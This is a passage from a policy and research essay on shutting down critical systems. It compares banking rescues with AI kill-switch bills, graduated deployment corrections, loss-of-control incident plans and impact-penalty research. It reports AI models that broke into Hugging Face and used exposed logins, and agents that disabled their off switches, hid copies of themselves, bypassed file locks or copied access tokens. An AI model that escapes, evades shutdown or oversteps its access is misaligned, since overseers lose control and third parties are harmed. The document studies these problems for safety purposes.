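People take more risks when they expect someone else to bear the losses, which economists call moral hazard. Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank of England, made the same objection in Bagehot's time, calling it a "most mischievous doctrine" that the Bank should keep money ready for bankers who had tied up their own. Overend and Gurney received large loans from the Bank in the panic of 1857 but still failed nine years later.

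Bagehot answered that in a panic someone has to lend, and only the Bank of England had the cash. That is a good reason to lend during a panic, but it does not address the risks bankers take beforehand because they expect help. His high interest rate and the Treasury's rule that any fund that claims must close are both meant to make rescue unattractive. Closing banks temporarily can also calm depositors, as in March 1933, when the US government helped end a panic by closing every bank in the country.

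Keeping the system running also gives an adversary more time. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four other services. A lender can calm frightened depositors by continuing to pay, but an intruder isn't acting out of fear and will use whatever access remains.

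### Which systems the case fits

The argument for keeping a system running is strongest where stopping it would be the main danger, as with an airliner in flight or a payment system whose members are mostly financially sound but frightened. The argument is weaker for driverless taxis, which can stop safely at the kerb but become a hazard when they stall in traffic.

Bagehot's remedy works poorly for fuel. A central bank's promise to keep paying is believable because the bank can create more money with the government's backing. A pipeline company can't create diesel, so its promise of deliveries can calm drivers only if the fuel exists and can reach the pumps by another route.

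The case is also weak when customers can easily go elsewhere, as Knight Capital's could.

For AI systems, a lot depends on the kind of backup. A hospital that runs ten copies of the same model lacks the protection of the Airbus arrangement, because whatever makes one copy misbehave is probably present in all ten. A simpler program from another supplier would be a better backup, as would staff who still practise doing the work by hand.

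The hardest cases are those in which an intruder has entered a system that people can't do without, as happened at Change Healthcare. The operator must choose between helping the intruder by keeping the system running and harming patients by shutting it down, unless it built a fallback before the attack that the intruder can't reach.

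## The case for graduated stops prepared in advance

An operator who can only leave a system on or switch it off will sometimes have to choose between two bad options, as Change Healthcare did. Some people blame this on poor preparation and want operators to plan a *graduated stop*, a series of restrictions matched to the danger, from slowing a system to shutting it down. An operator with such a plan could cut off one suspicious customer or disable one dangerous function, and could move hospitals to a backup before shutting down the main system.

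Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complains that when the US government had the two Anthropic models taken offline, it had "no graduated options" between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. Such options exist only if the developer builds the controls and customers arrange their backups beforehand.

### Deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is a detailed early plan for AI models that draws on how companies respond to hacking. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. The developer can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what it can do or what they use it for, or can shut it down.

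O'Brien and colleagues think developers should match the restriction to the danger. Limiting requests per hour would hamper a disinformation campaign, which needs a large volume of text. The limit would do little against someone who wants a single pathogen design, so a filter that blocks such designs would work better.

A developer can protect people who depend on its model by keeping an allowlist of customers who retain access when others lose it. In one hypothetical case, a developer raises its hourly limit and users build AI agents that run without interruption. Some of the agents try to destabilise a small country's government, and others steal computer-chip secrets. The developer brings back the limit for months, but approved customers such as emergency services and energy companies keep full access throughout. It also contacts safety-critical customers who are not on the list to help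 them switch to other systems.

If the developer has to cut off even those customers, they will need a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require such fallbacks and to excuse the developer from its promises of continuous service during an emergency. Without that exemption, the developer might come under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

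Developers have withdrawn models quickly before. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate much longer to withdraw a model built into many other products, especially if less cautious competitors can take their customers.

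Graduated stops work only if the developer controls access to the model. If anyone can download it, the developer can't restrict or shut down the copies.

### California's clause on critical infrastructure

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. When shutting a model down, the developer would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown.

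Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The infrastructure clause was fairly weak, since it let the developer decide how much weight to give the disruption and required no backup or lesser restriction. But it applied at the moment of a shutdown, which is when it matters most to consider the people affected.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) goes further, calling for a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which uses O'Brien and colleagues' term. Its sponsors cited the July break-in at Hugging Face when they introduced it, but Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

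The bill covers companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The bill exempts companies that offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

Four kinds of event count as an incident if they happen outside structured testing:

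- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

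The last definition is much broader than the usual meaning of loss of control, because it doesn't require anyone to have trouble regaining control. One of the bill's examples is an AI system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission. Read literally, that example could include a coding assistant that gives itself access to a locked folder to finish a job, even if it does no damage. However, the break-in at Hugging Face began during a structured test, so it is unclear whether it would count.

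The bill would let the Secretary leave out most of the gentler steps, although Lieu describes it as "graduated by design". The Secretary would have to require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring the steps in a separate list, which include slowing the model, limiting its users or computing power, disabling a capability, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

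Similarly, the Secretary must consider disruption of critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but an emergency order only has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Suppose a monitor catches a model used in 2,000 hospitals hiding its actions. A shutdown might well be proportionate to such a serious and immediate incident, even if most of the hospitals have no working backup. A careful Secretary would ask about the hospitals anyway, but the bill should require it. Congress could do this by applying the infrastructure duty to emergency orders as well.

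The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. The company must then preserve the model and its records, and tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. Because this notice comes after the order, users have no guaranteed time to prepare. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to $20 million a day.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout, so a company that petitions at the last moment could spend a week under a mistaken order before getting an answer. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Suspending the order during an appeal would be risky if the danger were real. But hospitals and banks that depend on the model have no right to petition under the bill, and it sets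 no conditions for lifting an order once the danger has passed.

The House record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. In August, Lieu said it had to pass this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

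### The British proposal

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems they run. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment lists no restrictions short of a shutdown.

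The amendment counts large-scale disruption to essential services as a catastrophic risk, but closing a data centre could itself cause such disruption, and the minister is not required to compare that harm with the risk the closure is meant to prevent. The amendment is better than the American bill on what happens after a closure. Operators would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before they could restart, and the High Court could order compensation. Data centres would also have to hold regular emergency exercises.

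Eleven MPs backed the amendment, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. When the bill reached the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net" (quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, citing the BBC). This is a good objection to blocking a model that runs abroad, but it is weaker if attackers are using a data centre in Britain.

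On 19 October the UK government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules would follow later. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes the new clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

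### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a plan for catastrophic incidents on the distinction between an AI system that is malfunctioning and one that is trying to avoid being stopped. Neither the American nor the British proposal prescribes different responses for these two cases.

In an accidental loss of control, no AI system is working against people. For example, thousands of trading agents might react to one another so quickly that a market runs out of cash before anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from one another ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers.

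In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to people's responses. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift. Resetting quickly, as a circuit breaker does, would be a mistake because the system could try again, having learned from its first attempt.

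Gruetzemacher sorts the responses into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt:

| Class | After an accident | Against an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic off switches, limits on how fast agents can act | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
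| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Class 2 measures would almost certainly be catastrophic in themselves, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for preventing something even worse. They are generally a poor fit for automatic circuit breakers, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

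Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should move up a class when the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the stronger measures would do. This would keep them from closing a cloud region, at a cost of perhaps $2 billion, to end a $10 million problem. But if they wait until the incident has done $2 billion of damage, closing the region brings the total to $4 billion. If they can see early that the damage will far exceed $2 billion, they should close the region immediately.

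Containing an adversarial system may not be enough to make a restart safe. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and revives it when restrictions ease. The scenario is speculative, but the general point is sound. If officials have to search for hidden copies before restoring service, restarting could take a very long time, and the people cut off would need much larger buffers.

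The plan's main weakness is that someone has to identify which kind of incident is under way, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to future work. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were evading restrictions but, in Lieu's view, had no malice and were only trying to complete a test. Officials who mistook a hostile system for a faulty one might reset it too soon. When officials are unsure, keeping restrictions in place until someone has checked is probably safer, but only if the people who depend on the system can manage without it that long.

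### Making shutdowns easier to bear

Gruetzemacher argues for investing in society's ability to tolerate shutdowns, with priorities including food supplies, medicines and backup power. Preparation would reduce the harm from a shutdown and, Gruetzemacher argues, make leaders more willing to order one when needed.

The argument is plausible. A minister who expects patients to start dying within hours will demand near-certainty before shutting down a hospital's AI model. If the minister knows the hospital has practised working without the model for a week, much weaker evidence could justify a two-day stop. Stopping earlier could prevent more of the damage.

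Gruetzemacher offers no data on how preparation affects leaders' decisions. The quick withdrawals of Tay and Galactica fit the claim, but both models were embarrassing their makers, which was reason enough to withdraw them. The evidence that preparation reduces harm is better, and includes the experience of the banks that had other ways to reach Fedwire.

Much of this spending would be useful even if no AI system ever got out of control. A hospital that can work without its AI model can also cope with a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy. Gruetzemacher considers such preparation politically easier than slowing AI development. But somebody has to pay for stocks and equipment that may sit unused for years. Gruetzemacher notes that no state has acted on existing research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

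Leaders who think a shutdown will be harmless may also order too many. A false alarm does little harm if the preparations work, but if they exist only on paper, a leader might order a disastrous stop that a more pessimistic one would have avoided.

### Delay, evasion and neglected backups

Critics can object that some failures, like Knight Capital's, happen too fast for a series of steps. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore trigger some restrictions automatically, but one of their invented cases shows that an automatic step can also be late.

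In that case, a copy of a model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power for designing an antiviral drug, so those customers get irrelevant answers. The developer has set the service to cut off most customers if users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. In the first hour, about 15% of responses are wrong, but people see only a tenth of those because the rest go straight into other software. Even if everyone who saw a wrong response complained, only 1.5% of all responses would be marked. The limit could not trigger until the second hour, when about 30% of responses are wrong. Measuring complaints as a share of the responses people saw would trigger the limit much sooner.

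The same case shows how preparation can save time. Once staff understand what has happened, at about 5 a.m., the security team's leader orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive, because the company's plan allows it. Knight's staff had no such plan. If the danger is serious enough, operators can start with a shutdown instead of trying milder restrictions first.

Another objection is that a capable system, or the people misusing it, may get around a partial restriction. In the antiviral case, the essential customers who keep their access keep getting wrong answers until the full shutdown. In another invented case, attackers use one company's leaked model to defeat the safety filters on a second company's model. The second company considers leaving approved customers connected but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws the model completely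 and moves safety-critical customers to simpler systems or human staff.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that partial restrictions sometimes won't work. Gruetzemacher would make some restrictions harder to evade by putting them beyond the reach of software. Robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their permission, and power plants could have physical shutdown controls. The risk of evasion is most serious when an AI system is actively trying to escape, because each mild restriction may warn it and give it time to prepare for the next. It would then probably be better to isolate the system completely at the start and use the gradual steps to restore service.

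The third objection is that backups decay if nobody uses them. Software changes, passwords expire and staff forget how to do the work by hand. Written evidence to the UK Parliament on the cyber security bill warns that many organisations have continuity plans they have never tested from start to finish. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that customers may neglect even the backups their contracts require. An earlier version of a model may also share the fault that led to the stop. The developer in the antiviral case refuses to restore older models until it has tested them for the same behaviour.

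Sobel's amendment requires exercises for data centres, which would mainly practise receiving and carrying out a shutdown order. The hospitals and banks that depend on them need live practice too, because a tabletop discussion is unlikely to reveal problems such as an expired password. A hospital could switch off its AI model for one announced afternoon every few months and treat patients without it. This would cause some disruption, but staff would know it was coming and could switch the model back on if a patient was at risk.

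## How impact-minimizing AI designs measure impact

The first three views (stopping first, keeping a system running and stopping in stages) leave the decision to people or to rules they set in advance. The fourth view moves part of that decision into the AI. An agent that helps run a payment network or a power grid would lose points for the disruption it causes, so it would avoid a needless freeze even if nobody had thought to forbid one.

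Most of these designs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a *reward*, and gradually favours the actions that bring more of it. A *side effect* is a change to the world that the task did not call for. If the designer leaves it out of the reward, the agent has no reason to avoid it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a powerful AI could filter the spam from one account by shutting down the internet. A designer could penalise that act, but nobody can list every act like it, so an impact penalty applies to changes in general.

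### The general formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and r is the reward for the task. The action leads to a new state, sₜ₊₁. The *baseline*, s′ₜ₊₁, is the state the world would be in then under some imagined course of events, such as the agent doing nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the distance between the two states as a number, and the weight β sets how heavily the design penalizes that distance.

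The weight β has to discourage side effects without ruling out changes that the task needs. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that could break a vase by taking a short cut with one that must break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the short cut earns 10 points, going round the vase earns 9, and making the omelette earns 10. Breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a distance of 4. With β at 1, the short cut is worth 6 after the penalty, so the robot goes round the vase. The omelette is also worth 6, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing, so the robot makes it. If β is below 0.25, the robot breaks the vase, and if β is above 2.5, it never makes the omelette.

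### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein's design has the same form, with different letters:

U = u − μR

The agent tries to maximize U = u − μR, where u is its success at the task, R is its impact, and μ is the weight given to impact. The design caps u but not R, so that the agent can't make up for an enormous impact by doing its task enormously well.

Impact-minimizing designs measure impact against a world in which the AI never started. To make that world a real possibility, the start-up signal would travel through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. X means the signal gets through, and ¬X means it doesn't.

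Every action moves some atoms for good, so R has to ignore trivial changes. Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. If V is one complete list of readings, the impact is

R = the largest value, over all possible V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The AI estimates how likely each list of readings is if it starts and if it doesn't, and R is the largest difference between those two probabilities for any list. An effect that nobody could predict therefore doesn't increase R. For example, if the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this happens to swing a close election, its impact is still low by this measure.

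Taken literally, the formula can assign a tiny impact to an AI that completely changes the future. Suppose the world would end up in one of a million equally likely states without the AI, and in one of a different million with it. The gap in probability for any single state is only one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the measure, and adding up all the gaps would solve this particular problem.

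They also suggest asking how much evidence someone would need, perhaps 50 years later, to tell whether the AI had ever run. A 19th-century Londoner who left no trace in any record probably had very little impact. If a small sample of evidence is enough to show that the AI ran, its impact was large.

Comparing whole worlds works well for cascading harm, because a clinic that can't pay its staff counts against the AI no matter how many steps separate the clinic from the AI's action, as long as one of the measurements reflects it. But the proposal is theoretical. Armstrong and Levinstein built no agent, and an AI would have to forecast nearly everything to calculate R.

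### Relative reachability and the vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by which states an agent can still reach, something an agent in a small simulated world can calculate. The simplest version measures only whether the agent could return to the baseline. Any irreversible act then brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

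*Relative reachability* measures how much the agent has lost access to across all states:

d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

Reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, it shrinks by a fixed percentage for each step needed to get there. A second version ignores the number of steps and depends only on whether the agent can reach x. Taking the maximum with 0 ensures that only losses of reachability count.

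Suppose a robot could reach 100 arrangements of a room before it moved a box. If it pushes the box into a corner and can then reach only 40 of them, the second version gives a distance of 0.6. If it pushes the box aside and can still reach 95, the distance is 0.05. In a test much like this, agents using relative reachability took the longer route that kept the box out of the corner, while agents using the simple measure pushed it into the corner.

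The choice of baseline mattered just as much. In one test, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent has 20 steps per attempt and earns 50 points for taking the vase off. An agent with no impact penalty did this almost perfectly. Krakovna and colleagues then added the step-counting version of relative reachability, with a baseline in which the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it went on to break.

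The penalty itself caused this damage. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent lost points at every step until it broke the vase.

Comparing the world with its starting state avoids this problem but can lead an agent to prevent changes it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Agents that combined this baseline with the relative reachability measure took the dish off the belt, because the customer would have changed the world irreversibly by eating it.

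The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the remedy that worked in both tests. It is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and from then on the baseline also contains an intact vase. This method still treats inaction as harmless, but doing nothing can cause harm when the agent is driving a car.

### Attainable utility preservation

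Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They assume that the designer will get the reward wrong at first and correct it later, which is no help if the agent has already wrecked the factory. Nobody knows the correct goal in advance, but a broken machine gets in the way of a great many goals, and probably of that one too. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, therefore penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

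reward(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all the other goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing. Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all goals, which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward, and λ is the weight.

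For example, a robot that does nothing could earn 10, 20 and 30 points on three other goals, or 60 in total. If it drives over a rack of tools, it could earn only 4, 20 and 24. The changes add up to 12, which is 0.2 of the original total. Turner and colleagues normally multiplied this fraction by a λ of 0.67, so driving over the tools reduces the robot's reward by 0.134.

The measure counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent whose operator was about to shut it down could disable its off switch without penalty, even though doing so would let it achieve far more on almost any goal.

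Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds with 30 randomly generated goals. A version that could plan ahead passed all five tests. The original version of relative reachability failed two. In one, the agent disabled its off switch, and in the other, it put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the choice of baseline and the decision to count only losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass if both are changed.

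Surprisingly, random goals work, and in one of the worlds five were enough. This is probably because an agent's chances of achieving different goals rise and fall together, so protecting a few of them protects many others.

The penalty's weight, λ, also mattered in these worlds. Finishing the task earned 1 point but ended the episode, which left the agent unable to achieve any other goal and made the penalty equal to λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

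### SafeLife

Those grids had only dozens of possible states. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a much harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns stand in the way and are worth no points. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent. The agent's reward does not include this score.

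The damage done by agents with no penalty fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as they became less clumsy. After that, they kept getting better at the task but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. A moderate penalty gave the best compromise, though it still left a lot of damage, and agents with a large penalty did nothing. On levels where some cells generate new life at random, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the generators.

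Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with just one other goal. They trained a neural network to compress the agent's view of the grid into a single number, and used that number as the reward for the other goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this goal and then trained on the real task while the penalty slowly increased. Its results, compared with those of the same learning method without a penalty, were:

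| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns near random generators | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The third row is the most encouraging because the environment in that task keeps changing by itself. Agents with the simple starting-state penalty usually earned nothing on that task, although they did less damage than Turner's agents on some of the static tasks.

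The method remained sensitive to its settings. Agents became more cautious when the penalty weight was five times its usual final value, and they stopped moving entirely at larger weights. Using four or eight other goals gave worse results than using one, the reverse of the small-grid results, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training levels, though they stayed below those of agents with no penalty.

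### Late and distant effects

The stepwise baseline has a serious gap. If an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, so the agent receives only a small penalty. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also includes a vase breaking on the belt, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage.

Much of the harm from an abrupt freeze is similarly delayed. In the invented town whose fuel pipeline stopped, the filling stations could keep selling fuel at the normal pace for five days. An agent that closed the pipeline and measured its impact at the pumps an hour later would find almost none.

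To catch such effects, the agent has to simulate and compare two futures, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from now on. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli illustrate how much this can change the penalty with an agent that its operator will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. A one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch, because an agent that waits can still disable it on the next step. A comparison with the future in which the shutdown happens gives a penalty of 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. With their usual γ of 0.996, the penalty is 250.

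Their agents compared the two worlds only once, nine steps ahead, so they would miss anything that happened afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences at every later step, giving each step less weight than the last. This can still give slow harm too little weight. If each step is an hour and the weight falls by 1% per step, a shortage five days away counts 30% as much as an immediate one. A shortage 32 days away, Georgia Tech's central estimate for refined fuels in California, counts less than 0.05% as much. A designer could choose longer steps or a slower decline, but the agent would still need a good forecast. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of a tiny simulated grid, while an agent in charge of a pipeline would have to predict whether drivers will panic.

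Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation can also miss harm far from the agent, because both measure what the agent itself can still do. If an agent at a payment company cuts off clinics that it never deals with, its own options may hardly change. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli acknowledge that effects far from the agent may not show up in the penalty. Second-order harm falls largely on such distant people, so this limitation matters more for infrastructure than it did in SafeLife. A designer could add goals that depend on those people, such as keeping clinics paid, but would first have to know who they are.

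### Side effects in today's agents

These experiments are now outdated as evidence about AI. The agents that companies use today are mostly language models working through tools such as email, calendars and command lines. Tests of these agents usually check whether they take actions the user has not authorised, and most agents sometimes do.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding products harmless requests in 500 scenarios, for a total of about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, two of which are rubbish. Three of the four products deleted another file that was the only copy of the login details for a live database.

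Three products that normally act without asking overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model they used. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before it continues and overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5%. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1 to 27.7% depending on the product, so asking first seems to prevent much of the overstepping. In *SNARE* (2026), a similar test with 10,000 runs, the overall rate was 19.51%.

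AI agents seem to make more unauthorised changes when the records they work on are linked to others. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models each attempted 201 office tasks, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorised change. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, which an ordinary test would have marked as successes, the figure was 12.8%. Unauthorised changes occurred in 21 to 22% of runs when the record had links to others, such as a repeating series of meetings or a support ticket about the same customer, compared with 9% when the record stood alone. The tasks differed in other ways too, but this is a bad sign for agents in payment or fuel systems, where almost everything has such links.

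The 15.2% figure is inflated in one respect, because more than a fifth of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and any change an agent made before asking a question counted against it. Among successful runs on the clear tasks, only 4.1% included an unauthorised change.

Tests like these set traps, so they can't show how often agents overstep in daily use. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, came closer by having another AI continue 100 real coding sessions towards one of three temptations. Across three recent models, overreach averaged about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and roughly seven in ten sessions got the lowest score. The models used a colleague's login in 1 to 6% of sessions, but the rate of overstepping for other temptations was as high as 94%. When written instructions forbade bypassing locks on files, two of the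 models stopped doing it, but Kimi K3 continued.

Lim and Neo cite a similar case that OpenAI reported from its own monitoring, in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job. The user had asked only to keep the job alive.

These tests measure whether an agent's actions are authorised, which is different from measuring their impact. An unrequested comment on a support ticket counts as unauthorised, though it probably hurts nobody. If an operator orders an agent to shut down a payment network and many clinics go unpaid, the agent has still done nothing unauthorised. Low rates of unauthorised action would therefore not show that an agent takes account of second-order harm.

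### What developers use instead of an impact penalty

No developer appears to have announced a deployed agent trained with the kind of impact penalty Krakovna or Turner proposed. One reason is that low impact is hard to define. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) called a formal definition "elusive".

The closest method for language models subtracts points for specific bad actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small model to complete tasks on a command line, rewarding success and penalising destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66. The model completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so this result is weak evidence of how the method would affect a capable agent. When Li and Shi used a penalty with no reward for success, the agent's success rate fell to zero every time, much as Turner's agents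 stopped moving when the penalty weight was too high. Li and Shi intended the method for agents that make phone calls for customers, but tested it on stand-ins for that work.

Li and Shi's penalty relies on a list of forbidden actions, so it loses the main advantage of an impact penalty, which is covering harms that nobody listed. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, stay closer to Turner's formula but replace the other goals with scores from weaker AI models that check each proposed action. In a text adventure game, this cut ethical violations by about two-fifths without lowering the agent's game score. Their method also adjusts the weight automatically, raising it after a violation and lowering it after safe actions. But this depends on someone noticing the violations, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

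In practice, developers rely more on restrictions outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several, including the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. Other software gives each action only the access it needs.

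Some of these checks still use reversibility, the idea behind relative reachability. *POLAR* (2026) presents one that scores how reversible an agent's next action is and blocks the action if it would be hard to undo. A check like this could easily rate pausing a payment service as safe, since one command restarts it, even though a clinic that closes during the pause may never reopen.

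## What an impact penalty says about stopping a running system

In most of the small test worlds researchers built for impact penalties, an agent could do nothing without harming anyone. An AI that runs a fuel pipeline or a payment network can't, because people depend on it every hour and the system freezes if the AI does nothing. Whether a penalty discourages or encourages this freeze depends mostly on the baseline the designer chooses.

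*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates the problem with a car on a highway. A cleaning robot can safely do nothing, but a car whose AI does nothing will probably crash. If the baseline is a world in which the AI does nothing, it includes the crash, and preventing the crash counts as impact. Starting the baseline from the moment the AI took over doesn't help if it took over from a human driver, since the car was already moving. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any continuous task in which a sudden interruption is harmful.

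### Three baselines for a fuel pipeline

A hypothetical pipeline shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Human operators handed it to an AI when it was delivering 100 units of fuel a day, and the AI has kept it at 100. The pipeline has since become harder to run, so the operators would now manage only 90. If nobody runs it, it delivers 0. The AI can continue, hand the pipeline back to the operators, or stop at once. Its impact is the absolute difference between the resulting flow and the baseline flow.

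The *starting-state baseline* is the world when the AI took over, with a flow of 100. The *never-deployed baseline* is the world as it would be today if nobody had ever switched the AI on. The operators would still be in charge, so the flow would be 90. For stepwise inaction, Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing on the latest step as having the same effect as switching the agent off, so the flow is 0.

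| Choice | Resulting flow | Penalty against starting state | Penalty against never-deployed | Penalty against stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Hand over | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 |

An immediate stop receives the largest penalty when the baseline is the starting state or the world in which the AI was never deployed, but no penalty when the baseline is stepwise inaction. If a designer chose stepwise inaction because it worked in the vase and sushi tests, the AI would lose 100 points for each day it kept the fuel flowing.

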